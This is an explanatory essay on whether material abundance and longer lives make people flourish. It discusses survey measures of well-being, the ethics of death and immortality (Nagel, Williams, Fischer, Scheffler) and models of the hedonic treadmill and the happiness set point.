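# Do abundance and low mortality make people flourish? The hedonic treadmill and the limits of welfare-based arguments for utopia

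## The question, and how well-being is measured

People now live longer and own more than at any earlier time. Global life expectancy was 32 years in 1900 and 73 years in 2023, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy*, which uses historians' estimates for 1900 and United Nations figures for 2023. Each number is the average age newborns would reach if that year's death rates applied throughout their lives. Deaths in infancy and childhood pulled the 1900 average down, so it does not mean that adults commonly died in their early thirties. Much of the later rise came from preventing these early deaths, though people also began to live longer at every age.

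For most of history, about half of all children died before they turned 15. Our World in Data's *Mortality in the past* (2019) gives a similar share for hunter-gatherers, Iron Age Mallorca and eighteenth-century Bavaria. The share had fallen to a quarter by 1950 and is about 4 percent today. According to UNICEF's *Child survival*, one child in 11 died before the age of five in 1990, compared with one in 27 in 2024. The under-five mortality rate fell by 3.9 percent a year between 2000 and 2015, but has fallen by only 1.5 percent a year since. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports 4.9 million deaths before the age of five in 2024, and the rate in the country with the highest mortality is 57 times the rate in the country with the lowest.

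Income grew too. Gross domestic product per person is the value of what an economy produces in a year divided by its population. HumanProgress' *Global income is rising* gives worldwide estimates of $2,021 in 1900 and $14,574 in 2016, in 2011 dollars, a sevenfold rise after inflation. The estimates come from the Maddison Project, a group of economic historians. The University of Groningen's *The Maddison Project new 2023 update illuminates origins of modern economic growth* puts the increase from 1820 to 2020 at 1,271 percent. Both increases are averages, and many people in poor countries have seen far less of the rise.

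Many visions of an ideal society promise plenty for everyone, little disease and few early deaths. How good such a society would be depends on whether these gains make lives lastingly better, and whether those better lives are also meaningful. One reason to doubt that the improvement lasts is the hedonic treadmill, the claim in psychology that people get used to improvements and in the long run are no happier for them.

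### The welfare-based argument

Welfare, in the philosopher's sense, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. "Well-being" means the same thing. A life can be admirable, or very useful to others, and still go badly for the person living it. Flourishing is a wider idea: a flourishing life is good in all its main respects, which include health, relationships, character and meaning as well as happiness. The case for abundance and low mortality as an ideal runs from welfare to flourishing:

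1. Better material conditions and lower mortality raise people's welfare.
2. The gain lasts.
3. Lasting high welfare is enough for a flourishing life.

Therefore a society of abundance and low mortality would be an ideal society.

The conclusion rests on the assumption that a society is ideal if its members flourish, which a critic worried about justice might dispute. The gain in premise 1 must also be large. If abundance moved people from misery to slightly milder misery, their welfare would be permanently higher but still low.

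Defenders of the welfare view accept all three premises. Defenders of the adaptation view can grant premise 1, since a pay rise or a bigger house pleases people for a while, but they deny premise 2 because they think the pleasure fades as the new circumstances become familiar. Defenders of the meaning view deny premise 3. They may concede that abundance would make people lastingly content, but they hold that a contented life can still lack something it ought to have.

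Researchers can test premise 2 by following the same people for years after their circumstances change. Premise 3 is harder to settle that way, because surveys can show that many satisfied people have little sense of purpose, but whether lacking purpose makes their lives worse is an ethical question.

### Three theories of welfare

Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists in, and since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) they have usually sorted the answers into three families.

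Hedonists hold that welfare is pleasure and the absence of suffering. On this view, a life goes better the more pleasant its experiences are, and nothing affects a person's welfare unless it affects how that person feels at some time.

Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. A desire is fulfilled when the wanted thing happens, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Because people often want things that turn out badly for them, many desire theorists count only the desires a person would keep if fully informed.

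Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Most lists include friendship, knowledge, achievement and pleasure.

Theories of well-being can disagree about the same life, as a case from Shelly Kagan shows. A businessman dies happy, believing that his family loves him, his town respects him and his firm is thriving. In fact, his wife was unfaithful, his children and neighbors were pretending, and his partner had been stealing from the firm. A hedonist has to judge that his life went well for him, since the deception never affected how he felt. A desire theorist judges that it went badly, because he wanted to be loved and was not. An objective list theorist agrees, because his life lacked real love and achievement. If he had wanted only to feel loved, and had not cared whether the love was real, the desire theorist would no longer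 judge that his life went badly, but the objective list theorist still would.

The choice of theory affects which premise an objection targets. Someone who counts meaning as one of the goods that make up welfare can accept premise 3, that lasting high welfare is enough, but dispute premise 1 on the ground that abundance does not raise welfare in this wider sense. The substance of the disagreement is the same either way. Kagan's businessman also gives a reason for caution about surveys, because he would have given himself top marks on all of them.

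### What surveys measure

The OECD's (2025) guidelines for national statistics offices divide subjective well-being into three parts. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgment of their life. Affect is how a person feels, usually at or around a particular time. Eudaimonia, a Greek word for living well, is the sense that what one does is worthwhile and meaningful, along with feelings of competence, autonomy and personal growth. The OECD regards each as valuable in itself and recommends measuring all three.

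The best-known measure of life evaluation is the Cantril ladder. Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible, and to say which step they stand on now. The Gallup World Poll, an annual survey in well over a hundred countries, uses this question, and the *World Happiness Report* ranks countries by the answers. The main alternative is a life satisfaction question, such as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", also answered from 0 to 10.

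Gallup's interviewers measure affect with a different question, "Did you experience the following feelings during a lot of the day yesterday?", and take a yes or no for each feeling. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the *World Happiness Report* chapter that contains the rankings, averages the answers on laughter, enjoyment and doing or learning something interesting into a positive affect score from 0 to 1. It averages those on worry, sadness and anger into a negative affect score on the same scale. The recall period is deliberately short, since the OECD considers reports on roughly the last 24 hours the most accurate because memory has less time to alter them.

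Researchers agree less on how to ask about meaning than on how to ask about life satisfaction. Britain's statistics office asks people how far they feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile, from 0 to 10. Gallup has at times asked for a yes or no on whether life has an important purpose or meaning. In a working paper for the OECD, Abdallah and Mahoney propose 12 elements of eudaimonia, four of which form a core set. Studies of meaning are therefore harder to compare than studies of life satisfaction. They also all measure people's sense of meaning, and a person could feel that a worthless project matters enormously or overlook the worth of a valuable one.

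Flourishing is the broadest kind of well-being that researchers measure. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 200,000 people in 22 countries, defines it as a state in which every aspect of a person's life is good, including their surroundings, and treats it as a matter of degree. The study's index averages the answers to 12 questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. The study also reports results without the financial questions, because it is debatable whether money is a part of well-being or a cause of it.

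### What an effect of 0.1 SD means

Studies of well-being use many different scales, so researchers often state their results in standard deviations (SD), which measure how far scores typically lie from the average. On the 0 to 10 scale, *Inequality of wellbeing* puts the world average before COVID-19 at 5.3 and the SD at 2.3. An effect of 0.1 SD is therefore about 0.23 of a point. The average would rise by that much if 23 of every 100 people moved up one step and the rest stayed where they were. It is also about the gap between Finland (7.76) and Iceland (7.54), first and second in the 2026 rankings. If scores followed a smooth bell curve, someone in the middle of the population who gained 0.1 SD would pass roughly 4 percent of other people, but the real distribution is not smooth, since a quarter of the world answers 5.

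An effect of this size may well justify a cheap program that reaches millions, but it gives little support to the welfare-based argument, which depends on welfare being high. Raising the world average from 5.3 to 8, a score no country reaches today, would take an increase of nearly 1.2 SD, or about twelve times this effect.

The SD also differs between groups. On the flourishing index of VanderWeele and colleagues, it ranges from 1.30 to 2.03 across countries, so a change of 0.1 SD can be 0.13 or 0.20 points. Converting back to points is the safer way to judge whether a change is big enough for people to care about.

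Average scores leave out the length of life, because interviewers can question only the living. A child who survives an infection and grows up to answer 5 does nothing to raise the average, yet has gained decades. Some researchers therefore multiply scores by years. The resulting unit, the WELLBY, is one point on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year, and appears in the Happier Lives Institute's *Converting MHa and SWB to WELLBYs* (2025). At a constant 5.3 points a year, 32 years of life come to about 170 WELLBYs and 73 years to about 387. Longer lives would thus add WELLBYs even if people adapted completely to better conditions. This calculation assumes that a year at 0 is worth nothing and that any year above 0 has positive value, which not everyone accepts.

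### Why the measures disagree

A nurse who spent yesterday in a crowded emergency ward may report worry and sadness, a 6 on the ladder, and a strong sense that the work is worthwhile. A retired man with a good pension and little to do may report laughter and an 8 on the ladder, but say that nothing he does matters much to anyone. Both can be answering accurately, because the questions measure different things. When people answer the ladder question, they compare their whole life with the best one they can picture for themselves, and *Insights From the Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, 2025) cites research in which many of them were thinking about money and status. When they answer questions about yesterday, they recall how they felt that day.

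People give different answers even to questions that look interchangeable. *Are international happiness rankings reliable?* (2025) compares the ladder and life satisfaction scores of people who answered both questions. The correlation, which would be 1 if the two answers always moved together, was 0.63 in the Gallup data and 0.56 in the Global Flourishing Study, so one answer accounts for only 31 to 40 percent of the variation in the other. The lower figure is more surprising because interviewers in the Global Flourishing Study had told people to keep the ladder in mind when they rated their satisfaction. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, and some reflects how people use numbers. In long interviews with 100 UK residents, Fabian (2024) found that many never choose the top of the scale.

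Measures of well-being can also diverge for whole countries. Sweden ranks second of the 22 countries in the Global Flourishing Study on life evaluation and 19th on meaning. The most telling example for the welfare-based argument comes from Helliwell and colleagues, who relate national averages from 2005 to 2025 to income, healthy life expectancy and four social conditions, such as having someone to count on. With the other factors held constant, a doubling of GDP per person is associated with a rise of about 0.2 steps on the ladder, and ten more years of healthy life with a rise of about a third of a step. Neither income nor healthy life expectancy has a detectable link with positive feelings the previous day, but social support and freedom do.

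These are correlations, and Helliwell and colleagues warn that causes may run both ways. If wealth improves people's moods by giving them more freedom, their method would attribute the improvement to freedom rather than wealth. Still, the data support premise 1, that better conditions raise welfare, if welfare is judged by the ladder. They offer very little support if it is judged, as a hedonist might, by yesterday's laughter and enjoyment.

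## The welfare view: better conditions and longer lives make people flourish

In medieval Europe the Church taught that people would find happiness in heaven and should not expect it on earth. Enlightenment thinkers believed that people could be happy in this life too, and that reason would show them how. In *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number*, the Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven (2015) uses survey data to check whether this promise came true.

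The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham gave the belief a radical form in 1789. He defined happiness as the sum of a person's pleasures and pains, and held that the best action or law is the one that produces the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Followers of this doctrine, utilitarianism, have a short defense of premise 3, that lasting high welfare is enough for a flourishing life. If only pleasure and freedom from pain are good for people, then someone with plenty of pleasure and little pain is missing nothing that would be good for them. Friendship and character matter on this view only as sources of happiness.

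Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Introduction and Summary*, the opening chapter of a textbook on well-being, ask readers to imagine choosing where to be born. They argue that the best society is the one where people feel best about their lives. Someone making that choice would also want to know their chance of surviving childhood, which average satisfaction leaves out. The thought experiment is therefore a reason to count length of life as well.

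Defenders of the welfare view can also appeal to respect for people's own judgment. Veenhoven recalls that learning about utilitarianism led him to conclude that governments should provide what makes people feel well, without deciding in advance what is good for them. By the same reasoning, a critic who tells contented people that their lives lack something is overruling their judgment of their own lives. This argument is weaker when people are badly misinformed, as Kagan's deceived businessman was.

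### Why removing poverty, pain and early death is a gain

In *The Great Escape*, the economist Angus Deaton (2013) calls the escape from poverty and death the greatest in human history. His title comes from a film about prisoners of war. A prisoner who escapes from a camp is better off whatever they do next, and defenders of the welfare view can say the same of people who escape hunger and disease. But according to The New Republic's review of the book, *What If Your Humanitarian Donations Are Making Things Worse?*, Deaton gives as much attention to the inequalities that remain as to the escape itself.

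All three theories of welfare support the claim that removing these evils is a gain. Hedonists accept it because hunger and pain feel bad, and desire theorists because almost everyone wants to be rid of them. Objective list theorists accept it partly because sickness and want keep people from friendship, knowledge and achievement. The gain does not depend on whether the person's life has a purpose. Treating a man's abscess makes him better off even if he then spends the afternoon doing nothing. That is enough for premise 1, but premise 3 requires more, because a man without toothache can still be lonely or aimless.

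*Life is Getting Better* (Veenhoven, 2010) offers defenders evidence that the gains are large. It compares 143 nations, home to about 90 percent of the world's people, on income per person and on a combined measure of how long and how happily people live. The correlation was 0.85. Income also correlated with happiness alone (0.78) and with life expectancy alone (0.67). Rich and poor countries differ in much besides income, so these figures do not show that higher income caused the longer, happier lives. Veenhoven gives several explanations. Few people in rich countries now die of hunger or violence, and people have more freedom to choose a life that suits them. He also thinks humans evolved in tough conditions and therefore thrive on the complexity and competition of modern life. If he is right about that, a society in which nobody had to struggle for anything might lose part of what makes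 modern life good.

Producing more has not always made people better off. Bones and teeth suggest that early hunter-gatherers were better nourished and had less disease than farmers in later agrarian societies, although both lived about as long. Veenhoven concludes that human life got worse with the move to farming and better with the move to industry.

He regards how long and happily people live as the most inclusive measure of quality of life, because long, happy lives are a sign that people's surroundings suit them and they have the abilities to cope. The measure leaves out what he calls the utility of a life, its worth to other people or to the world, which he thinks nobody can measure soundly. He grants that useful lives are not always happy and that some happy people are of no use to anyone. Defenders of the meaning view would say that his measure leaves out something essential.

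### Adding up the years

The WELLBY multiplies life satisfaction scores by years lived, on the assumption that a person's lifetime welfare is the sum of their welfare in each year. By this measure, longer lives are a gain even if people adapt completely to better conditions.

Veenhoven's measure, happy life years, applies this idea to whole countries:

happy life years = life expectancy at birth × average happiness ÷ 10

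If life expectancy is 60 and average happiness is 5, a country has 60 × 0.5 = 30 happy life years. If happiness is 8 instead, it has 48.

Global life expectancy rose from 32 years in 1900 to 73 in 2023. If the average happiness score were 7 at both dates, happy life years would have more than doubled, from 22.4 to 51.1, although people would be no happier on any given day. The score of 7 is used only to hold daily happiness fixed, since nobody surveyed happiness in 1900 and today's world average is well below 7.

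Something like this seems to have happened in the United States and Japan. Veenhoven calculates that over about 35 years, Americans gained 6.5 happy life years and the Japanese gained 5, almost entirely because they lived longer. Average happiness stayed about the same in both countries, though some economists dispute this. If the added years were good, even a perfect hedonic treadmill would not have cancelled the gain.

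Adding up years in this way treats very different lives as equal. Eighty years at 3.75 and 40 years at 7.5 both come to 30 happy life years. Veenhoven counts them as equal but accepts that other people may prefer one to the other. The sum also ignores the order of events, so a life that starts badly and ends well scores the same as one that starts well and ends badly, though many people would prefer one to the other.

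### The neutral point

The neutral point is the score at which living another year is neither good nor bad for the person. Happy life years, like WELLBYs, place it at 0. With a constant score, the general formula is:

lifetime welfare = years lived × (score − neutral point)

The table gives the totals for a constant score of 7. The unit is one point for one year.

| Neutral point | 32 years | 73 years | Gain |
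|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 224 | 511 | 287 |
| 5 | 64 | 146 | 82 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the neutral point is 5, the gain is less than a third of what it is at 0. At 7 there is no gain, and above 7 the extra years make the life worse.

The neutral point also affects how much a society should value longer lives compared with daily happiness. Raising happiness from 7 to 8 throughout a 73-year life adds 73 points wherever the neutral point lies. Matching that gain by adding years lived at 7 would require about 10 more years if the neutral point is 0, but about 36 if it is 5.

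The choice of neutral point also affects comparisons with the past. Veenhoven argues that earlier people cannot have had as many happy life years as people in modern nations, even if they were perfectly happy, because they died too soon. At the 1900 life expectancy of 32 years, a life rated a perfect 10 totals 320 points, far below the 511 for 73 years at 7. If the neutral point is 5, however, the shorter life scores higher, by 160 points to 146.

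Survey answers do not show where the neutral point is, because people are not told which step marks a life not worth continuing. A neutral point of 7 is hard to accept, since the world average before COVID-19 was 5.3 and an extra year would be bad for the average person. A neutral point of 5 would mean that an early death is no loss to the quarter of the world who answer 5. Zero is probably too low, because it implies that a year of the worst life a person can imagine is no worse for them than no year at all, and a year of unrelieved agony surely is worse. A neutral point between 0 and 5 seems most defensible. If it is 2, the gain from 32 to 73 years is 205 points, so the argument from length keeps most of its strength.

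### Death as a deprivation

Nagel (1970), in *Death*, argues that death is bad for the person who dies because of what it takes away, even though the dead feel nothing. If a woman dies at 30 and would otherwise have had 40 more good years, her misfortune is the loss of those years. Philosophers call this the deprivation account.

Nagel defends the view that death is bad because it deprives people of the good things more life would have brought. He answers three objections, the most familiar of which is that nothing can be bad for a person unless they find it unpleasant. He asks readers to imagine an intelligent adult whose brain injury leaves him with the mind of a contented infant. A custodian meets all his needs and he does not mind his condition, yet most people would think something terrible had happened to him, because they compare his state with the life he could have had. Nagel thinks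 we should judge death by the same comparison.

Another objection is that there seems to be no time when death harms anyone, because a living person has not yet died and a dead person no longer exists. Nagel replies that the person who suffers the loss can be identified by his history and his possibilities, even though the loss has no date within his life.

The remaining objection comes from the Roman poet Lucretius, who observed that nobody is troubled by the endless time before their birth and inferred that nobody should fear the time after death. Nagel replies that someone who dies at 30 could have lived longer, but nobody could have been born much earlier, since that would have made them a different person. He admits in a footnote that he finds this reply too sophisticated to explain a difference that people feel so simply.

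The deprivation account fits the argument from length, and Nagel also gives that argument further support. He thinks that experience itself has positive value, so life can be worth living even when its bad elements outweigh its particular pleasures. Anyone who agrees has a reason to place the neutral point low. But hedonists have to say that the injured man has lost nothing if he is as happy as before and lives as long. A defender of the welfare view who finds that unbelievable needs a wider theory of welfare than Bentham's.

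Nagel compares Keats, who died in his twenties, with Tolstoy, who died at 82. Keats lost more, but it does not follow that Tolstoy lost little. People may think a death at 82 acceptable only because few live much longer, but Nagel doubts that a loss is less bad because it is normal. If everyone were bound to die after six months of agony, the agony would be just as bad. If people normally lived for a thousand years, a death at 80 would be a tragedy, and he suggests that such a death may already be a tragedy that happens to nearly everybody.

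### Would the added years be empty?

The argument from length depends on people continuing to find life worthwhile. In a 1973 essay, Bernard Williams doubted that they would, using the example of Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. Elina takes an elixir that keeps her at age 42 for 300 years. By then everything bores her, so she refuses another dose and dies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nagel holds that death is an evil whenever it comes, while Williams considers premature death a misfortune but thinks it good that people are not immortal.

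Williams's reasoning depends on what he calls categorical desires. Most desires are conditional on being alive. For example, a man who expects to be alive tomorrow wants not to have a toothache then. A categorical desire, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up, gives him a reason to be alive at all. Williams thinks a person with a settled character has a limited number of these desires and would fulfill or lose them all in an endless life. The person could acquire new ones by changing character, but might have little reason now to look forward to becoming someone so different.

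John Martin Fischer's 1994 reply to Williams, which Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarizes, distinguishes self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can do it may never want to climb it again, but people can enjoy good meals and music again and again if enough time passes between occasions. Williams's argument overlooks repeatable pleasures, so it does not show that an immortal must run out of things to enjoy. The reply assumes that spacing restores the pleasure, which depends partly on how people adapt.

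Fischer goes further in *Life Is Good*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, arguing that an immortal could study physics for a while, turn to a novel or the piano, and come back to physics refreshed. Ordinary people are often bored and sometimes lose friends or marriages, but nobody concludes that their lives are not worth living, so he sees no reason to hold an endless life to a higher standard. He also takes up Nagel's thought experiment in which you choose every Monday between another healthy week and a painless death. Fischer would always choose the week, and he regards this as equivalent to choosing to live forever. But someone who chooses week by week can stop, as Elina did, so the two choices are not quite equivalent.

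That option matters for a more cautious version of Williams's argument. The philosopher Gorman concludes that some people with unusual psychological features might enjoy an immortal life, but that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. The bet is much less alarming if a person can withdraw from it.

Fischer also considers the possibility that Williams is right and every project runs out. He compares such a life to a long flight with nothing to read but the airline magazine, where the passengers are bored but would not want the plane to explode. Fischer would choose a life of modest pleasures without projects over death, although he agrees that it would lack the meaning a human life can have. His argument supports the claim that extra years are good for people, but it does not support premise 3, since few would call a life of permanent boredom flourishing.

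Samuel Scheffler's objection to immortality is about value more than boredom. The philosopher John Danaher, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, sets out Scheffler's reasons for thinking that an endless life would hardly be a human life. People judge success by stages of life, so learning to read is an achievement for a child but not for an adult. Ideas such as safety, harm and loss get much of their meaning from the fact that people can die. Choices matter because time spent on one thing is lost for another, whereas an immortal could always do the other thing later. In *Fear, Death, and Confidence*, Scheffler accepts that fearing death is reasonable, but argues that personal immortality would undermine people's confidence in the value of what they do. He thinks this confidence depends even more on other people living on after us.

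In *Agency, Scarcity, and Mortality*, Ferrero (2015) agrees that choosing and valuing require scarcity but denies that they require death. He argues that opportunities must be scarce, and that they could be scarce even in an endless life. An immortal father who misses his daughter's wedding, for example, has missed it for good. If Ferrero is right, Scheffler has shown only that a life without lost chances would be hard to recognize as human, not that a life without death would be.

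### Lives of 90 or 120 years

Most of this dispute concerns endless life, and very little of it counts against living to 90 or even 120. Elina lost interest in life after more than three centuries. As Danaher points out, Scheffler argues against a life that cannot end, and most advocates of longer lives do not ask for that. A person who expects to die at 120 still passes through stages, runs risks and has to choose between careers. Ferrero, too, defines mortality as the fact that a life must end, whatever its length.

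Scheffler's view may even favor longer lives over very short ones. According to John Templeton Foundation's *The Legacy Paradox*, he thinks a moderate scarcity of time is one of the conditions under which people value things. A child who dies at three has far too little time. Much of the rise in life expectancy from 32 to 73 came from preventing deaths in infancy and childhood, which Williams and Nagel agree are misfortunes.

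Williams's worry still applies to some long lives, because categorical desires can run out at any age. A widower of 75 whose work is finished and whose friends have died may have fewer reasons to go on than Elina had at 100. Extra decades would help him only if he found new reasons to live, and money and medicine do not guarantee that he will.

The debate also assumes good health. Elina stays 42, and Fischer's weekly choice is between death and a healthy week. Someone who lives from 90 to 120 at an average score of 7 gains 60 points if the neutral point is 5. If illness and bereavement keep the average at 4, those years subtract 30 points, though they would still add 60 if the neutral point were 2.

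## The adaptation view: people get used to what they gain

Defenders of the welfare view can count longer lives as a gain even if people feel no better from day to day, because they add up welfare over the years. The original version of the adaptation view threatens this argument too. It holds that people keep returning to a state in which they feel neither good nor bad, and a year in that state adds nothing to a hedonist's total, however comfortable the surroundings.

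Brickman and Campbell (1971), in *Hedonic Relativism and Planning the Good Society*, took the idea of adaptation from research on perception. The psychologist Harry Helson had argued that people judge a weight against the weights they have lifted before, so a medium weight feels heavy to someone used to light ones. He called the weight that seems neither heavy nor light the adaptation level, and held that every new weight shifts it a little. Brickman and Campbell thought pleasure works the same way. In their view, a pay rise pleases people because it is more than they are used to, and the pleasure ends once they are used to it.

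According to Luhmann and Intelisano's *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* (2018), Brickman and Campbell compared the pursuit of happiness to a treadmill because they inferred that people can stay happy only if things keep getting better, unless they stop judging their experiences at all. They also concluded that "the happiest adult is one who had a moderately unhappy childhood", because almost everything later compares well with it. These conclusions are bleak for anyone planning a good society, since people would adapt to whatever the planners gave them.

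### Lottery winners and accident victims

Brickman later looked for evidence with Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. Their *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978) compared 22 winners of the Illinois lottery, 29 people whom accidents had left paraplegic or quadriplegic within the past year, and 22 people who had gone through neither. The winners had received between $50,000 and $1 million. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. The winners also took less pleasure in everyday events than the comparison group did.

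Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006) calculated in *Beyond the hedonic treadmill* that the accident victims in the study were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large difference. Yet people often cite the study as proof that neither fortune nor disaster matters for long. The think tank Hot or Cool, for example, wrongly reports that all three groups were about equally satisfied. Readers were surprised that the victims' average was above the middle of the scale. This shows that outsiders expect paralyzed people to be more miserable than they are, but not that the victims had become as happy as they were before.

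People with paralysis may also rate their happiness too high, because they may be comparing it with that of others with paralysis or with their own despair just after the accident (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999, *Hedonic Adaptation*).

The result for the winners is weak for a different reason. If scores varied as much as the 0.75 figure implies, the margin of error on a difference between two groups of 22 is about 0.7 points. Winners could therefore have been anywhere from half a point less happy than other people to 0.9 points happier. Nobody had measured anyone's happiness before the win or the accident, so the groups may also have differed from the start. Much larger studies of lottery winners now exist and are a better guide to the effects of money.

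### A model of the treadmill

The weakness of the 1978 study does not count against the mechanism, which researchers can state precisely. Frederick and Loewenstein give a standard version, which in its simplest form has two equations:

felt welfare = conditions − reference level

next reference level = reference level + *a* × (conditions − reference level)

The reference level is what a person is used to, and *a* is a fraction between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of adaptation. If *a* is 0, the reference level never changes, and if *a* is 1, it catches up with current conditions after one period. The table sets *a* to one half and compares a single jump in conditions from 10 to 20 with steady growth of 2 per period.

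| Period | Jump: conditions | Jump: reference | Jump: felt welfare | Growth: conditions | Growth: reference | Growth: felt welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 18.75 | 1.25 | 18 | 14.25 | 3.75 |

After the jump, felt welfare halves every period and approaches zero. With steady growth, it rises and levels off at 4, where adaptation removes 2 each period and growth adds 2. In general, steady growth brings felt welfare to the growth per period divided by *a*. By period 4, the person with growing conditions feels better than the person who jumped, despite having less.

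The reference level rises each period by *a* times felt welfare, so total felt welfare over any stretch of time equals the rise in the reference divided by *a*. The jump from 10 to 20 therefore adds 10 ÷ 0.5 = 20 points in total, whether the person lives for another ten periods or another thousand. Without adaptation, it would add 10 points every period. Losing the gain subtracts the same 20 points. Some researchers suspect, however, that people adapt more slowly to losses. If *a* is one quarter for losses, the fall back to 10 subtracts 40 points, and the person would have been better off without the gain.

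Frederick and Loewenstein illustrate the model with a week of daily outcomes, such as the number of encyclopedias a salesman sells. Five sales on Tuesday feel good, at +2, because he is used to three. After he sells 12 on Wednesday, five sales on Friday feel bad, at −1, because he is now used to six. People don't always adapt this way. Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in the 1917 revolution seem to have judged their circumstances by their old wealth for the rest of their lives, although the model implies that they would have got used to having less.

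### Why a finished utopia would feel like nothing

Suppose an ideal society has made conditions as good as they can be and keeps them there. Because conditions no longer improve, felt welfare settles at zero. People who lived through the change would enjoy it for a while, but their grandchildren would be used to it from birth. Societies with conditions fixed at 20 and at 1,000 would feel the same to live in, and a poor country improving by 2 points a period would feel better than either.

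A planner who took the model literally might make childhood worse so that conditions could keep rising over each person's life. This would turn Brickman and Campbell's remark about unhappy childhoods into a policy, and few people would call the result ideal. One could conclude that felt welfare, as the model defines it, is not what a society should maximize, or that the model leaves something out.

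Frederick and Loewenstein favor the second conclusion. An average pizza still tastes good, and nobody needs to remember a worse one to enjoy it. They suggest adding a constant, *c*, for how pleasant an experience is in itself:

felt welfare = *c* + (conditions − reference level)

The constant would be large for food and sex and small for exam grades, which people value mostly by comparison. In a finished utopia the gap is zero and people feel *c*. If *c* is above the neutral point, the argument from length works again. How good the utopia is then depends on what it has in abundance. People might keep enjoying ample time with friends long after they had stopped noticing the size of their houses.

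### Comparison with other people

People also judge what they have by what others have. In Brickman and Campbell's account, a salary higher than last year's can still disappoint someone whose coworkers earn more. In *Relative Income, Happiness, and Utility*, Clark, Frijters and Shields (2008) brought the two comparisons together in economics, arguing that people may value their income relative to other people's or to their own past income.

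Suppose half of the reference level depends on a person's own past and half on the average conditions of everyone else. If one person jumps from 10 to 20 while the others stay at 10, that person's felt welfare is 10 at first. It falls as the new conditions become familiar, but stops at 5 because the others still have only 10. If everyone jumps to 20 together, each person's felt welfare is only 5 at first, then falls to 2.5 and eventually to zero.

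This would help explain the Easterlin paradox, the disputed finding that richer people are happier than poorer ones at any given time but that countries do not become happier as they grow richer. It also weakens the case for abundance as an ideal, which is that everyone should have plenty. Comparison with the average cannot raise the welfare of a whole society, because what some people gain from being above the average, others lose from being below it. If people mostly compare themselves with those who have more, comparison lowers the society's overall welfare.

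Dignum, Geerlofs and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*, combined adaptation and social comparison in a computer simulation. Each simulated person has a baseline of well-being, a speed of adaptation and a group whose incomes they compare with their own. Comparison could stop people from returning fully to their baselines after a change in income. People with low incomes and high baselines were the most likely to get stuck at a lower level after a large shock. Comparing oneself with worse-off people helped with recovery from losses, and the harm was slightly smaller when people compared themselves mainly with others like them. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, including that a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. They show how adaptation and comparison could interact, but they aren't evidence about how much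 real people adapt.

### Why evolution might have produced adaptation

Adaptation keeps the senses useful over a huge range of conditions. Someone who walks indoors from bright sunlight can barely see, but after a few minutes can notice one bulb burning out among hundreds. Frederick and Loewenstein think that adaptation to pleasure and pain may do a similar job. In their example, a newly arrested man is put in a seven-foot cell. A nine-foot cell would seem hardly better to him, because both are so far from freedom. Once he is used to prison, he feels less miserable and also cares much more about getting the larger cell. Adaptation has shifted his attention from his lost freedom to an improvement he might get. It may also protect the body, because long periods of intense fear or stress contribute to ulcers and heart disease.

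The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker turned this reasoning into a formal model in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2007). They treat happiness as a measuring instrument that people use to rank their options. Happiness can only rise and fall within bounds, and people cannot tell apart options that differ only slightly in how happy they would make them. A thermometer with only a few marks is most useful if the marks lie close together around the temperatures one expects. Similarly, natural selection would favor people whose happiness is most sensitive around the level of success they can currently expect. Their own past and their peers' success are both evidence of that level, so the model accounts for both adaptation and social comparison.

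Gershman (2025) offers a related explanation in *Subjective functions*, proposing that people and artificial agents could set their own goals by pursuing whatever they expect to turn out better than predicted. Someone who has learned the way through a maze can predict the reward at the end perfectly, so the goal no longer attracts them. In a gambling experiment that Gershman cites, people's moment-to-moment happiness depended strongly on whether recent outcomes had beaten their expectations. He also describes agents that care partly about the reward itself. For them, a goal keeps some of its appeal after the surprise has gone, much as *c* remains in Frederick and Loewenstein's equation.

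These accounts explain why a moving reference level would be useful, but they do not show that it catches up completely. Diener and colleagues suggest that evolution also favored a usual mood above neutral, because people in a good mood are more willing to explore and take up new goals.

### The set point and its revisions

By the 1990s many psychologists thought that people return to a personal level of happiness rather than a neutral one. Bruce Headey and Alexander Wearing proposed that personality fixes this level. Extraverted people tend to be happier and neurotic people less happy, and personality affects which good and bad events happen to a person. In 1996 David Lykken and Auke Tellegen called this level the set point. From a study of twins, they estimated that genes account for about 80 percent of the differences between people in the stable part of their happiness.

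That number concerns only the stable part of happiness, and it does not show that social conditions matter little. For happiness measured at one time, Luhmann and Intelisano put the average heritability estimate at 30 to 40 percent. Heritability also measures differences between people in a particular population and does not measure how high the average could go. Height is highly heritable, yet children in many countries grow taller than their grandparents did because they eat better. If an ideal society gave everyone equally good conditions, genes would explain nearly all the remaining differences in happiness, even if the conditions had made everyone much happier.

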